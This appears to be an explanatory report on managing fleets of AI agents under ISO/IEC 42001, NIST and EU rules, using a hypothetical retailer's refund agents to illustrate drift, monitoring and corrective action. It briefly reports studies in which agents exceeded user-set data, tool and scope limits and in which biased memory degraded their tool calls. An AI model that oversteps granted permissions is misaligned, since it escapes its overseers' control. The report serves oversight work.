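# Governing large numbers of AI agents with management systems: standards, monitoring and behavioural drift

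## Management systems, agent fleets and drift

A management system is the set of policies, roles, processes, records and reviews by which an organisation sets objectives and checks that it meets them. Companies have long used such systems to control product quality, workplace safety and information security. In 2023 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a standard, ISO/IEC 42001, that applies the same method to artificial intelligence. Standards bodies, researchers and software vendors now propose using management systems to govern AI agents, which organisations have begun to run in large numbers. An agent can behave wrongly from its first day or start to later, and a method that finds one of these faults can miss the other.

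### Plan, do, check, act

The method comes from manufacturing. *Circling Back* (Moen and Norman, 2010) traces it to Walter Shewhart, an American statistician whose 1939 book divided mass production into specification, production and inspection. Shewhart argued that these steps should form a circle instead of a line, because an inspection tests a specification much as an experiment tests a hypothesis. W. Edwards Deming, who had edited the lectures behind the book, took a four-step version to Japan in 1950: design the product, make it, sell it, then test it in service and ask users what they think. According to the writer Masaaki Imai, Japanese executives recast this as plan-do-check-act. Imai did not name the executives, and nobody has since claimed credit for the change or disputed his account.

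Deming disowned the plan-do-check-act cycle. In a 1990 letter he called it a "corruption", and he warned audiences that the English word "check" means to hold back. His own cycle was plan-do-study-act. Moen and two colleagues later added a prediction to its planning step, so that people compare what happened with what they expected and learn why a change worked. Moen helped Deming at 70 seminars, and the article takes Deming's side, but the difference it describes is real, because an organisation can check a result against a target without learning what caused it.

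ISO kept the word "check". In guidance on ISO 9001, its standard for quality management, ISO (2019) describes the four steps as follows:

- Plan: establish objectives and build the processes that will deliver them.
- Do: carry out the plan.
- Check: monitor and measure processes and results against the objectives.
- Act: take action to improve the results.

During planning, top management also gives each process an owner with the authority to run it, and decides what to measure and which results to record. The cycle applies to a single activity as well as to the whole organisation. ISO wrote this guidance for the 2015 edition of ISO 9001, which a new edition has since replaced. *ISO 9001:2026*, an article from the American National Standards Institute, describes most of the revision as editorial but lists stronger requirements for managing change. It reports that over one million organisations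 in 189 countries use the standard.

Much of the later argument about AI agents depends on the exact vocabulary of management system standards (MSS). ISO's *Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use* (2023), a draft that ISO circulated to its members for a vote, contains the core definitions. An objective is a "result to be achieved". A requirement is a need or expectation that is stated, implied by custom, or obligatory. A nonconformity is the "non-fulfilment of a requirement", and corrective action is action to eliminate its cause and prevent it from happening again, so repairing the single faulty item is not enough. An audit is a systematic and independent process for gathering evidence and judging how far an organisation meets the criteria.

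ISO's *What's the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* distinguishes internal audits, which it calls first-party, from external ones, which are second-party or third-party. A third-party audit can lead to certification, in which an outside body confirms in writing that the management system meets a standard. A system can be certified only against a standard that contains requirements, not one that offers only guidance.

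Most ISO management system standards that contain requirements now share one structure, though ISO lists exceptions, such as its quality standard for medical devices. Before 2012 each committee wrote its standard in its own way. The directives that bind the committees now prescribe identical clause numbers, clause titles, core text and core definitions (ISO/IEC, 2021). The first three clauses cover scope, references and terms, and the other seven cover context of the organisation, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. The contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) follows this order, with additions such as an AI system impact assessment. A company that already has a quality or security system can therefore extend it to cover AI.

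The same directives forbid a management system standard from setting performance levels for the adopting organisation's products or services. ISO 9001 therefore sets no limit on how many faulty kettles a manufacturer may produce, and a management system standard for AI cannot set an acceptable error rate for an agent's service. The organisation must choose that rate itself, so two companies with very different tolerances for error could both meet the standard. Organisations also have some latitude in what they record. Many requirements use the verb "determine", which ISO notes in its 2023 draft does not specifically call for documented evidence.

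### From one agent to a fleet

*Terms and definitions*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, takes its definition of an AI agent from ISO: an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve goals. This is broad enough that it arguably includes a thermostat. Organisations worry about a narrower class of agent, which is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools that change things outside it, such as a payment system or a customer database. A fleet is all the agents that one organisation runs, whoever built them.

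A hypothetical retailer runs 400 refund agents across its shops, countries and product lines. Its engineers built some, and a vendor supplied the rest. Each agent reads a customer's request, looks up the order, decides whether to grant the refund and, if so, sends the money. Under the retailer's written rule, agents should refund an item if the customer returns it unused, with proof of purchase, within 30 days of buying it. They should refuse any other request, and they should pass every claim above €200 to a member of staff. Each agent handles 50 requests a day, so the fleet makes 20,000 decisions daily.

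At two minutes per decision, reviewing everything the agents decide would take about 667 hours a day, or 83 people working eight-hour shifts, and the retailer would have saved little by using agents. People must therefore rely on samples, automatic checks and alarms, and someone has to decide in advance what to look for.

Ownership also becomes unclear. In *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026) describe "agent sprawl", which occurs when hospital departments and vendors introduce agents separately. They list four problems: duplicate agents, uncertain accountability, inconsistent controls, and access to tools that outlasts its original purpose. They drew this list from published guidance and research, and tested their framework's practicality in informal talks with health IT and security leaders. They did not measure how often the problems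 occur. None of the problems is specific to hospitals. For example, if the manager who commissioned the retailer's shoe-refund agents moves to another job, those agents keep paying refunds.

Four hundred agents built on the same model, with the same instructions and order-lookup tool, may well all make the same mistake about a refund rule on the same day. Four hundred clerks who misunderstand the rule will tend to do so in different ways, and one may notice another's mistake. Agents also pass work to one another. Prakash and colleagues describe an insurance eligibility check that sets off a claims process, which in turn affects other departments' work. An agent's owner may then be unable to see where its error does harm.

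The retailer would begin the plan-do-check-act cycle with the written rule, a limit on the share of wrong decisions and a named owner for each group of agents. Once the agents are running, staff would compare a sample of their decisions with the rule. The result depends heavily on what the sample is compared with. If the share of wrong decisions exceeds the limit, the owner would find and remove the cause.

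### Deviation and drift

An agent's intended behaviour is what the organisation has decided, in writing, that it should and should not do. A deviation is any difference between intended and actual behaviour, including one present from the first day. Drift is a change over time that moves an agent's behaviour away from intended behaviour. To detect a change, people need a baseline, which is a record of earlier behaviour to compare with later behaviour.

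Suppose the retailer's agents have always counted the 30 days from delivery, although the rule counts them from purchase, and they decide 4 per cent of requests wrongly both at launch and six months later. This is a steady deviation. It would be drift if their error rate started at 1 per cent and rose by half a percentage point each month.

| Months since launch | Wrong decisions, steady case | Wrong decisions, rising case |
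|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 4% (800 a day) | 1% (200 a day) |
| 2 | 4% (800 a day) | 2% (400 a day) |
| 4 | 4% (800 a day) | 3% (600 a day) |
| 6 | 4% (800 a day) | 4% (800 a day) |
| Change from baseline at month 6 | 0 points | 3 points |

A before-and-after comparison subtracts the share of wrong decisions at baseline from the share in a later month. In the steady case both shares are 4 per cent, so the result is zero every month, however carefully the retailer measures. Yet the steady fleet does more damage over 180 days, making 144,000 wrong decisions against about 90,000 in the rising case.

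To find the steady error, a member of staff draws 500 decisions at random, works out the right answer to each request under the rule and counts the mismatches. About 20 will be wrong, which puts the true error rate at roughly 4 per cent, give or take 1.7 points. One such sample is enough to show that there is a problem, but drift takes longer to establish. With 500 decisions a month, a rise from 1 to 1.5 per cent is too small to distinguish from chance, and the gap from the baseline does not exceed what chance would usually produce until around the fourth month.

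ISO's definitions favour the comparison with the rule. A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement, whether or not anything has changed, so the retailer's date error counts as one from the first day. Many technical measures of drift work the other way and compare a system with its own past. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding when a language model should answer, abstain or hand over to a person, offers a simple statistic for two consecutive versions of a system:

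$$D = \frac{n_{\text{changed}}}{n}$$

Here n is the number of requests in a test set that both versions handle, and n_changed is the number on which they choose different types of outcome (for example, one answers and the other escalates). D is therefore the share of requests for which the update changes the type of outcome. *RADE* notes that a value above zero is not in itself a failure, since the update may have improved matters, and that D misses changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same.

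The refund example shows both limits. If the retailer's engineers correct the date error, about 4 per cent of outcomes change and D rises to about 0.04, although every changed decision is now right. D stays at zero if a new version grants the same refunds as before but pays €80 where it should pay €60, or if the old and new versions share the date error.

Researchers use the word "drift" inconsistently, and some papers with it in their titles measure deviation rather than change over time. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examined whether agents overstepped the limits their users had set on data, tools, scope and time. The rate of overstepping hardly changed across four repeated runs, with a standard deviation below 0.02 for every model. Among the tasks where an agent overstepped at least once, it did so in about 83 to 86 per cent of runs on average. This is a stable fault, like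 the retailer's date error, so comparing one run with the next would not reveal it.

### Where drift comes from

The best-documented source of drift is a change to the model itself. Most organisations rent their models from a provider and reach them through an endpoint, an address to which their software sends requests. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers alter a model's weights, its safety policies and the infrastructure behind it while the endpoint stays the same. A company that rents a model may therefore get new behaviour without notice, whereas it can choose when to adopt a new version of an ordinary software library.

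*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises several studies of changes in model behaviour. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large differences on several tasks. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under an unchanged model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. These studies tested question-answering or conversation, so they show that a rented model's behaviour can change, but not how much an agent's payments or database entries would change with it.

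When the researchers in the 2023 comparison put the same questions to the same version again, its answers changed at rates of 2.8 and 7.0 per cent. The retailer could therefore see a D of several per cent even if the version had not changed. Before it blames an update, it should run the old version twice and measure how much the outcomes differ.

The organisation can also cause drift when it changes the agents' instructions or tools. For example, an engineer might add "be generous to loyal customers" to the instructions, known as the prompt, and some agents might begin to waive the 30-day limit. Or the order-lookup program might start to return the dispatch date in the field that used to hold the purchase date, so that agents apply the rule correctly but to the wrong date. Testing the model alone would not reveal either problem.

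An agent's error rate can rise because its inputs change, even if the agent itself does not. Suppose the refund agents decide 1 per cent of ordinary requests wrongly but 20 per cent of requests about goods from outside sellers, because those receipts look different. The retailer sells no such goods at launch, but once they account for about 16 per cent of requests, the overall error rate has risen from 1 to 4 per cent. Repeating the launch tests would show no change, since the agents still handle the original kinds of request as before. For this reason *RADE* recommends testing each update on two sets of requests, a fixed one for comparison over time and a fresh one that reflects how requests have changed.

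Agents accumulate context and memory, and many keep notes from earlier work that they read before they act. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how stored knowledge can become less accurate when an agent repeatedly summarises its notes, losing a little each time. At the retailer, a note might begin as "supervisor allowed a refund on day 34 because the parcel was late". The next summary reads "late refunds are allowed when parcels are late", and the one after that "late refunds are allowed".

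The same paper proposes measuring this by turning the current memory and a trusted reference text into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and computing the distance between them. This requires having a trusted text to begin with, and it may be too coarse for rules, because sentences that say 30 days and 60 days can have very similar embeddings. For a wider effect, in which biases in memory pull an agent away from its original instructions, the paper relies on *Agent Drift* (2026), whose figures come from simulated workflows.

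There is experimental evidence that bad memories change what agents do. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) gave models the same tasks with no memory, neutral memory and biased memory, five times each, and examined their tool calls, the requests a model sends to outside programs. It measured harm as the rate of degraded calls with biased memory minus the rate with neutral memory, which removes any effect of simply having more text to read. Every model made worse calls when its instructions directly contained biased memories. The effect persisted when separate memory software chose what to store and retrieve, and when only a small fraction of the retrieved memories was biased. The experiment compared these conditions and did not follow agents over time, so it supports the idea that biased memory can cause drift but does not measure how fast drift develops.

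Permissions tend to widen. During a holiday rush, a manager at the retailer raises the agents' payment limit from €200 to €1,000 so that staff can catch up, and nobody lowers it afterwards. The rule still sends claims above €200 to a person, but the payment system no longer stops an agent that ignores the rule, and sooner or later one pays out €600. Prakash and colleagues list lingering tool permissions among the signs of agent sprawl, but they do not measure how often these lead to wrong actions. Wider permissions let drift from other sources do more harm, even though they do not change the agents' behaviour by themselves.

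The last source is interaction between agents, which is the hardest to see when agents are tested one at a time. The retailer has a separate agent that labels customers as trusted or doubtful. The refund agents begin to accept the "trusted" label in place of proof of purchase, while the labelling agent treats each granted refund as a sign that the customer is trustworthy. Each refund therefore makes the customer's next one easier to get, and wrong refunds rise month by month. Each agent may still behave as it did at launch when tested alone on its old requests. Prakash and colleagues cite research in which teams of more than four or five agents could perform worse because of the effort of coordination. That finding concerns team size and does not show that a team gets worse over time.

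Interaction also makes corrective action harder, because the owner of the refund agents could search them for a fault that lies in how another department uses their results. ISO warned that in ordinary business processes, too, the cause and effects of a failure may lie in different processes.

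## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires of an organisation that runs agents

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, so it covers the retailer for both the refund agents its engineers built and those it bought. The standard's text, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), sets out its main requirements in clauses 4 to 10 and marks them with the verb "shall". Its annexes list controls (measures that maintain or change a risk) and give guidance on applying them. None of its 26 definitions covers agents, so the standard treats an agent like any other AI system, and the retailer has to work out what each clause means for its 400 agents.

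### Clauses 4 to 7: scope, policy and planning

Clause 4 requires the retailer to determine what could affect its management of AI, such as consumer law and its contracts, and who has a stake in the agents. The retailer must also determine its own role, which is producer for the agents its engineers built and customer for the vendor's agents. The role can affect which requirements and controls apply.

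The organisation then sets and documents the scope of its management system, which may cover only part of the organisation. If the retailer includes 250 agents of its own and leaves out 150 from the vendor, the later clauses apply only to the 250, even though a customer asking for a refund cannot tell which kind of agent is answering.

Under clause 5, top management must establish an AI policy that suits the organisation's purpose, provides a framework for objectives and commits the organisation to meeting the requirements that apply to it and improving its management system. Top management must also assign responsibility for conforming to the standard and for reporting on performance. One person could hold both responsibilities for all 400 agents. The clause does not require an owner for each agent, so the retailer could meet it and still overlook the shoe-refund agents whose manager has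 moved to another job.

Planning under clause 6 begins with criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The retailer needs an assessment process that gives consistent and comparable results when repeated. Staff estimate each risk's consequences for the company, individuals and society, judge its likelihood where they can, and compare the result with the criteria. Suppose the average refund is €40 and the criteria allow at most €8,000 a day in refunds that break the rule. If staff expect the agents to wrongly grant 4 per cent of 20,000 daily requests, the expected loss is 800 refunds, or €32,000 a day. This is four times the acceptable amount, so they must treat the risk.

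The retailer must also assess how the agents' deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and society, and take the results into account in its risk assessment. For example, an agent may misread the faded paper receipts of customers who do not use a smartphone, or a fraudster may discover that mentioning a late parcel produces a refund on day 40. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes the impact assessment as required where a system could have a high impact. The clause contains no such threshold, although the guidance lets an organisation specify the circumstances that call for an assessment. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives more detailed guidance on how to carry one out.

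The standard requires objectives to be measurable "if practicable". The retailer might aim to keep wrong decisions below 2 per cent in every product line. It would also have to decide who is responsible, what resources they need, when they should finish and how to evaluate the result.

Clause 7 covers resources, competence, awareness, communication and documents. Its competence requirements apply to people, so the retailer needs evidence that the staff who review refunds understand the refund rule. The retailer must also control changes to the documents its management system needs. Under the standard, the retailer decides whether these documents include the agents' prompts. They should include them, because one edit to a prompt can change the behaviour of every agent that shares it.

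### Clauses 8 to 10: operation, checking and correction

The requirement most relevant to drift is in clause 8. The retailer must control planned changes, review the consequences of unintended ones and act, where necessary, to limit harm. *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of the standard, has the same wording. For the retailer, unintended changes include a provider's unannounced update to a rented model and the loss of conditions from a note in an agent's memory. But staff can review only the changes they notice, and clause 8 prescribes no method for detecting them.

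The retailer must repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals or when significant changes "are proposed or occur", whereas the wording for the impact assessment is "are proposed to occur". On a literal reading, a retailer that discovers a silent model update must repeat the risk assessment but can leave the impact assessment until its next planned date. The difference may be a drafting accident, and a careful organisation would repeat both.

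Clause 9 requires the retailer to decide what to monitor and measure, which methods give valid results, and when to take and analyse the measurements. The retailer might draw 500 decisions a month from each of ten product lines and check them against the refund rule. At two minutes per decision, this would take about 167 hours a month, roughly the work of one full-time employee.

Internal auditors examine the management system rather than the refunds. They check whether it conforms to the standard and to the organisation's own requirements, and whether the organisation has put it into effect. At the retailer, they would look for the monthly samples, proof that the reviewers were competent and signs that somebody acted on the results. Twelve complete reports are good evidence of a working sampling process, even if the error rate in each is 4 per cent.

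Top management must review the management system at planned intervals and consider trends in nonconformities, monitoring results and audit results. Trends can show that an error rate is rising, but not that a steady rate is too high, so managers also need to compare the results with a limit.

Clause 10 sets out what to do about a nonconformity. Suppose a reviewer discovers that the agents count the 30 days from delivery instead of purchase. The retailer would take these steps:

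1. Correct the agents and deal with the consequences, for example by deciding whether to honour refunds that they have promised but not yet paid.
2. Find the cause, which might be a prompt that mentions 30 days without a starting date.
3. Check whether the vendor's refund agents, or agents that handle exchanges, have the same fault or could develop it.
4. Carry out any further action needed and draw a new sample to see whether it worked.
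5. Change the management system if necessary, perhaps by adding late deliveries to the tests that every agent must pass before release.

Searching for the same fault elsewhere is especially useful in a fleet, where agents often share mistakes. The retailer has to decide what to record as one nonconformity. Recording every wrong refund separately would mean opening 800 files a day, but if only a breach of the 2 per cent limit counts, staff may never look for the cause of a single disastrous payment. The standard requires corrective action to be appropriate to the effects of the nonconformity, so the retailer could group routine errors and investigate serious ones individually.

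### Annex A and the Statement of Applicability

Once the retailer has chosen controls for its risks, it compares them with Annex A to check that it has not left out a necessary one. The annex lists 38 controls under nine headings. Dhiman and others describe the headings as nine control objectives, but the life cycle heading contains two objectives, so there are ten in total.

| Heading in Annex A | Controls | Example at the retailer |
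|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | A policy on which refunds agents may decide alone |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Roles, and a channel for staff concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Records of the models, data and tools that agents use |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | The effect of wrong refusals on customers |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Tests before release, then monitoring and logs |
| A.7 Data | 5 | The quality and origin of order records |
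| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | A way for customers to report harm |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Keeping agents to their intended tasks |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Division of responsibilities with the vendor |

The Statement of Applicability lists the controls that the organisation considers necessary and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. The retailer does not have to adopt all 38 controls. For the vendor's agents, which it does not develop, it could exclude A.7.2, on managing data for development. It can also add its own controls, such as a payment limit that an agent cannot override. Designated managers must approve the resulting treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

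Annex B offers guidance on every control. Organisations can modify it or replace it with their own methods, and they do not have to justify doing so in the statement of applicability.

No control in Annex A expressly requires an agent registry, though the retailer could hardly apply the standard without knowing which agents it runs. Control A.4.2 covers resources such as data, tools, computing power and people. Its title in the Indian edition is "Resource documentation", and the matching guidance has the same title in the contents list from Standards Australia. Open Security Architecture's third-party table of the controls, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, gives A.4.2 the title "AI system inventory and documentation", which could mislead readers into thinking that the standard requires a list of all AI systems.

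Control A.9.4 requires the organisation to ensure that people use an AI system according to its intended uses and accompanying documentation. It applies if a shop manager makes refund agents settle warranty claims. Faults like the date error fall under the controls on testing (A.6.2.4) and monitoring (A.6.2.6) instead, because the retailer is using the agents for their intended task and they are doing it wrongly.

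Under A.6.2.6 the organisation defines what the system needs while in operation, including at least monitoring, repairs, updates and support. According to the guidance, performance can change even when a system does not learn during use, usually because of "concept or data drift in production data". Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as the arrival of receipts from outside sellers. Concept drift is a change in the right answer for a given input, as when a new consumer law extends the refund period. The guidance mentions retraining as a response, but retraining is more suitable for a model that the organisation trains than for an agent whose behaviour has changed because of its memory, prompt or tools.

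The metrics in the guidance also come from conventional machine learning. Its example is the F1 score, which combines two kinds of error:

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

Suppose that out of 1,000 refund requests, agents rightly grant 690 (true positives, TP), wrongly grant 30 (false positives, FP) and wrongly refuse 10 (false negatives, FN). The F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), is 1,380 / 1,420, or about 0.97. It stays the same whether the 30 wrong refunds cost €5 or €500 each, and it does not reflect which customer records the agents opened. An organisation that measures agents only by this score can miss harmful actions that lead to a correct decision.

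A.6.2.8 requires event logs at least while the system is in use. The guidance suggests recording the time of each use, the data the system operates on and any outputs outside the intended range. A €600 payment would stand out in such a log. To find the date error, the retailer would also need the order date each agent used and the decision it reached, because the refunds themselves look normal. A separate draft, ISO/IEC 24970, covers AI system logging in more detail, including which events should trigger an entry.

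Under A.10.3, the retailer needs a process to ensure that its use of suppliers' products fits its approach to responsible AI. Annex B recommends that it require corrective action from a supplier whose system does not perform as intended. The retailer may be able to get this from the firm that built its refund agents, but it has much less influence over a large provider whose model it rents. Its practical options with that provider are to negotiate notice of changes, run its own tests regularly and keep another model ready.

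A.3.3 requires a way for staff and contractors to report concerns, and A.8.3 requires a way for outsiders such as customers to report adverse impacts. For A.3.3, the guidance recommends anonymity or confidentiality, qualified investigators with adequate powers, escalation to management and protection from reprisals. The two channels will bring in reports of different errors, because customers tend to complain about wrong refusals but have little reason to report a refund they should not have received. The date error always favours the customer, so a clerk is more likely than a customer to report it.

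### What the organisation decides for itself

The standard does not define where one AI system ends and another begins in a fleet. A note to clause 6 allows an organisation to consider risks for each system or for "groupings of AI systems". The retailer could treat its refund agents as one system, as ten product lines or as 400 separate systems. Suppose ten furniture agents decide 20 per cent of requests wrongly and the other 390 agents decide 1 per cent wrongly. The fleet then makes 295 wrong decisions a day out of 20,000, or about 1.5 per cent. If the retailer applied a 2 per cent limit only to the whole fleet, the fleet would pass even though the furniture agents' error rate is ten times the limit.

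Assessing agents in smaller groups would reveal this problem but take more work. Checking 500 decisions from every agent each month would mean checking 200,000 decisions, which would take about 6,667 hours, the work of some 40 people. Assessing very small groups can also miss faults that arise between agents, so the retailer would have to assess the refund agents together with the agent that labels customers.

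An organisation also chooses its own measure of drift, which could be the share of outcomes that change after an update, the F1 score or the share of decisions that break the rule. The requirement for valid results gives an auditor some basis for challenging a poor choice, such as a comparison between two versions that share the date error.

The guidance suggests considering expert advice, the expectations of those affected and the performance of comparable processes without AI when setting thresholds. If clerks used to decide 3 per cent of requests wrongly, the retailer might start from that figure. But it may need a stricter limit for agents, because their errors are less scattered than the clerks'.

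How often staff check the error rate has a large effect on the damage. In the rising case, the rate reaches the 2 per cent limit after two months. If staff could measure it exactly every month, they would find the breach at month three, after the agents had made about 13,500 wrong decisions since crossing the limit. An annual check would find it at month twelve, when the error rate would be 7 per cent and the number of wrong decisions about 270,000. The standard sets no minimum frequency. An auditor could argue that annual measurement is not a valid method for a service that changes several times a year, but the retailer could dispute this.

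### Proposals to adapt the standard to agents

Security specialists propose filling some of these gaps by managing each agent much as companies manage employees' access to computers. According to Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents*, every agent should have an owner, a clear purpose, limited access and a defined life cycle. Organisations would register agents when they introduce them, review them periodically and retire those they no longer need. Temporary agents would expire automatically, and long-lived ones would need regular justification for their access.

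The article also recommends giving an agent less authority than the person it supports, issuing it short-lived login credentials and ensuring that the organisation can revoke its permissions immediately. Each meaningful action should be traceable to a particular agent. If an agent starts to act outside its intended scope, security staff should investigate it as they would a person.

The article presents much of this as what ISO/IEC 42001 means for agents, but the standard does not require an expiry date or a separate owner for every agent. An organisation can still make these proposals binding on itself. Clause 9 covers the organisation's own requirements, so if the retailer's management system requires every agent to have an owner and an expiry date, its internal auditors must check for both, and an agent without an owner is a nonconformity.

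These rules would help with the shoe-refund agents and the payment limit that a manager raised during the holidays and forgot. They would not catch the date error, because an agent can have an attentive owner, a narrow purpose, minimal access and a December expiry date and still count from the wrong day until it expires. The article gives recommendations but no trial results, so it does not show how much registration and expiry reduce wrong actions.

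### Obligations and execution logic

Koch and Wellbrock (2026) raise a broader objection in *Beyond Task Success*. They argue that standards specify what an organisation should govern and monitor, but not where a system should check an approval limit, how it should block an unsafe action or what evidence it should keep for a later dispute. They call this the governance-to-action closure gap. Their argument is based on 15 research papers and nine official frameworks or standards documents, which they selected and coded by hand. They ran no experiments, so their work supports the claim that the texts lack this detail but does not measure how often its absence causes harm.

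The retailer's management system, for example, can contain the rule that a person must approve any refund above €200, but somebody still has to decide whether to put the rule in the agent's prompt, in the program through which it requests payments or in the payment system itself. If the payment system blocks unapproved refunds above €200, the limit holds even if the agent disregards its prompt.

Koch and Wellbrock propose a test for deciding which requirements a system can enforce while an agent is acting. For a requirement r, they consider whether the relevant event is observable before or at the moment of action (O), whether the rule is clear enough to automate (D, for decidable), whether the system can intervene in time without defeating the task (T), and whether logs or other evidence can later show what happened (A, for attestable). Each answer is yes or no. In logical notation, where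 ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

$$O(r) \land D(r) \land T(r) \Rightarrow \text{candidate for runtime control}$$

$$A(r) \land \neg\big(O(r) \land D(r) \land T(r)\big) \Rightarrow \text{check afterwards}$$

Applied to the retailer, with refunds that agents pay before the goods reach the warehouse, the test gives these results:

| Requirement | O | D | T | A | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
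| Staff approve refunds above €200 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Block the payment until someone approves it |
| The returned item is unused | No | Yes | No | Yes | Inspect the goods later and compare them with the refund |
| Agents treat customers fairly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Staff review cases and decide |
| The vendor tests each model carefully before supplying it | No | No | No | No | Settle it in the contract and choice of vendor |

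The test is useful because it keeps an organisation from trying to automate every rule. Koch and Wellbrock warn that aggressively enforcing vague or untimely rules can make agents less useful without making them much more trustworthy. Their formulas are less precise than their explanation, though. The fairness requirement satisfies the formula for checking afterwards, since logs can show what the agents did, but the paper assigns rules with contested meanings to human judgement.

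Defenders of management standards can reply that ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to leave this work to technical controls. The list of controls in Annex A is explicitly incomplete, and clause 6 requires an organisation to determine whether it needs others. Clause 8 then requires it to implement its controls and monitor their effectiveness. A standard that applies to hospitals, banks and shops could hardly specify when one retailer's payment program should stop a transfer. Koch and Wellbrock accept much of this reply. They describe the frameworks as intentionally high-level and say their practical value for agents depends on translating them into technical controls.

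The reply explains convincingly what the standard is for, but a practical difficulty remains. Two retailers could both list a refund limit in their Statement of Applicability, even if one enforces it in the payment system and the other only mentions it in a prompt. The requirement to monitor effectiveness should expose the weaker control if the second retailer tests whether an agent can exceed the limit. If it only checks that the prompt states the limit, the control will appear to work until an agent refunds too much.

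### What a certificate attests

An organisation can follow ISO/IEC 42001 without seeking certification. The standard specifies requirements but does not cover certification arrangements, according to Standards Australia's introduction to it, *Spotlight on*. Dhiman writes that certification is voluntary and that accredited bodies issue certificates, which are typically valid for three years with annual surveillance audits. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42005 offers only guidance on impact assessment, so an organisation cannot be certified against it.

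A certificate attests that the management system met the requirements within its stated scope, so a certified retailer should have a policy, assigned responsibilities, a risk process, evidence of monitoring and a procedure for correcting faults. Standards Australia's list of typical records also includes impact assessments, event logs, internal audit reports and the results of management reviews.

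ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the organisation's processes rather than to a particular AI system, as Dhiman emphasises. A certificate therefore does not confirm that refund agents make few errors or comply with the law, and it does not cover agents outside its scope. The retailer's agents make about 7.3 million decisions between two annual audits, and its engineers may change the model, prompts and tools several times in that period. The retailer has to use its own monitoring to detect any effect of those changes.

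Anyone who relies on a certificate should therefore read its scope and, if the organisation will share it, the Statement of Applicability. A customer could also ask for the retailer's error limit and latest sample results, and ask how it groups its agents. The customer would learn more about the refunds from these answers than from the certificate. Studies of older management standards provide evidence on whether certification changes what organisations do.

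CEN, the European standards committee, approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in March 2026 without changing the text, and gave national bodies until September to adopt it. Making it a harmonised standard under the EU's AI Act is a separate step.

### Guidance written for agents

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence, finished ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023, before organisations ran agents in large numbers. Dhiman identifies a widening gap between agents and the three main governance texts: ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The draft on logging would give organisations more detail about what to record, but it applies to AI systems in general.

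NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026. Koch and Wellbrock describe its concerns as identity (which agent is acting, and for whom), authorisation (what that agent may do) and protocols (the common rules by which agents exchange information with tools and with one another). Shared standards in these areas could help the retailer tell a vendor's refund agent from its own in the payment records, and withdraw one agent's access without stopping the rest. The initiative is a programme for developing standards, so it does not yet give the retailer requirements it can seek certification against.

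NIST is also revising its voluntary Risk Management Framework, whose four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Dhiman reports that others have proposed an additional profile for autonomous systems that use tools. Help Net Security describes how the existing functions might apply to agents. Staff would map the systems an agent reaches and the effects of its actions, measure its risk by its autonomy, permissions and access to sensitive data, and adjust its permissions as its behaviour changes. An agent that can make payments would receive the same scrutiny as an employee with privileged access.

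Singapore offers more practical advice to organisations that deploy agents. Its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, recommends limiting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deployment. It also recommends deciding when a person must approve an action, testing agents and controlling them throughout their life cycle, and giving users the information they need to use agents responsibly. The retailer could use the framework to choose controls that Annex A leaves unspecified, such as the approval point at €200, and then use the management system to check whether those controls work.

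## What EU law requires when an agent's behaviour changes

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts its strictest duties on providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name, while a deployer uses the system in its work. Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

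An agent's use determines whether it is high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) matches common types of agent with the laws their actions trigger. A customer service agent that pays refunds must normally disclose that it is an AI system, and data protection law applies to it. It is not high-risk unless it feeds into decisions such as granting credit. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, even if it runs on the same model. The high-risk rules therefore do not cover the hypothetical retailer's 400 refund agents, but they do cover an agent that screens applicants for its shop jobs.

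### Substantial modification

A conformity assessment covers a system as it stands at release. The Act deals with later changes through the concept of substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as a change after release that meets two conditions. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment, and the change either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed. In logical notation, where ∨ means "or":

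$$S = \neg F \land (R \lor P)$$

S stands for a substantial modification, F for a foreseen or planned change, R for an effect on compliance with the requirements, and P for a change to the intended purpose. P would be true if a recruitment agent began to recommend which existing employees to dismiss. If the agent only began to word its interview invitations differently, the change would be unforeseen but not substantial.

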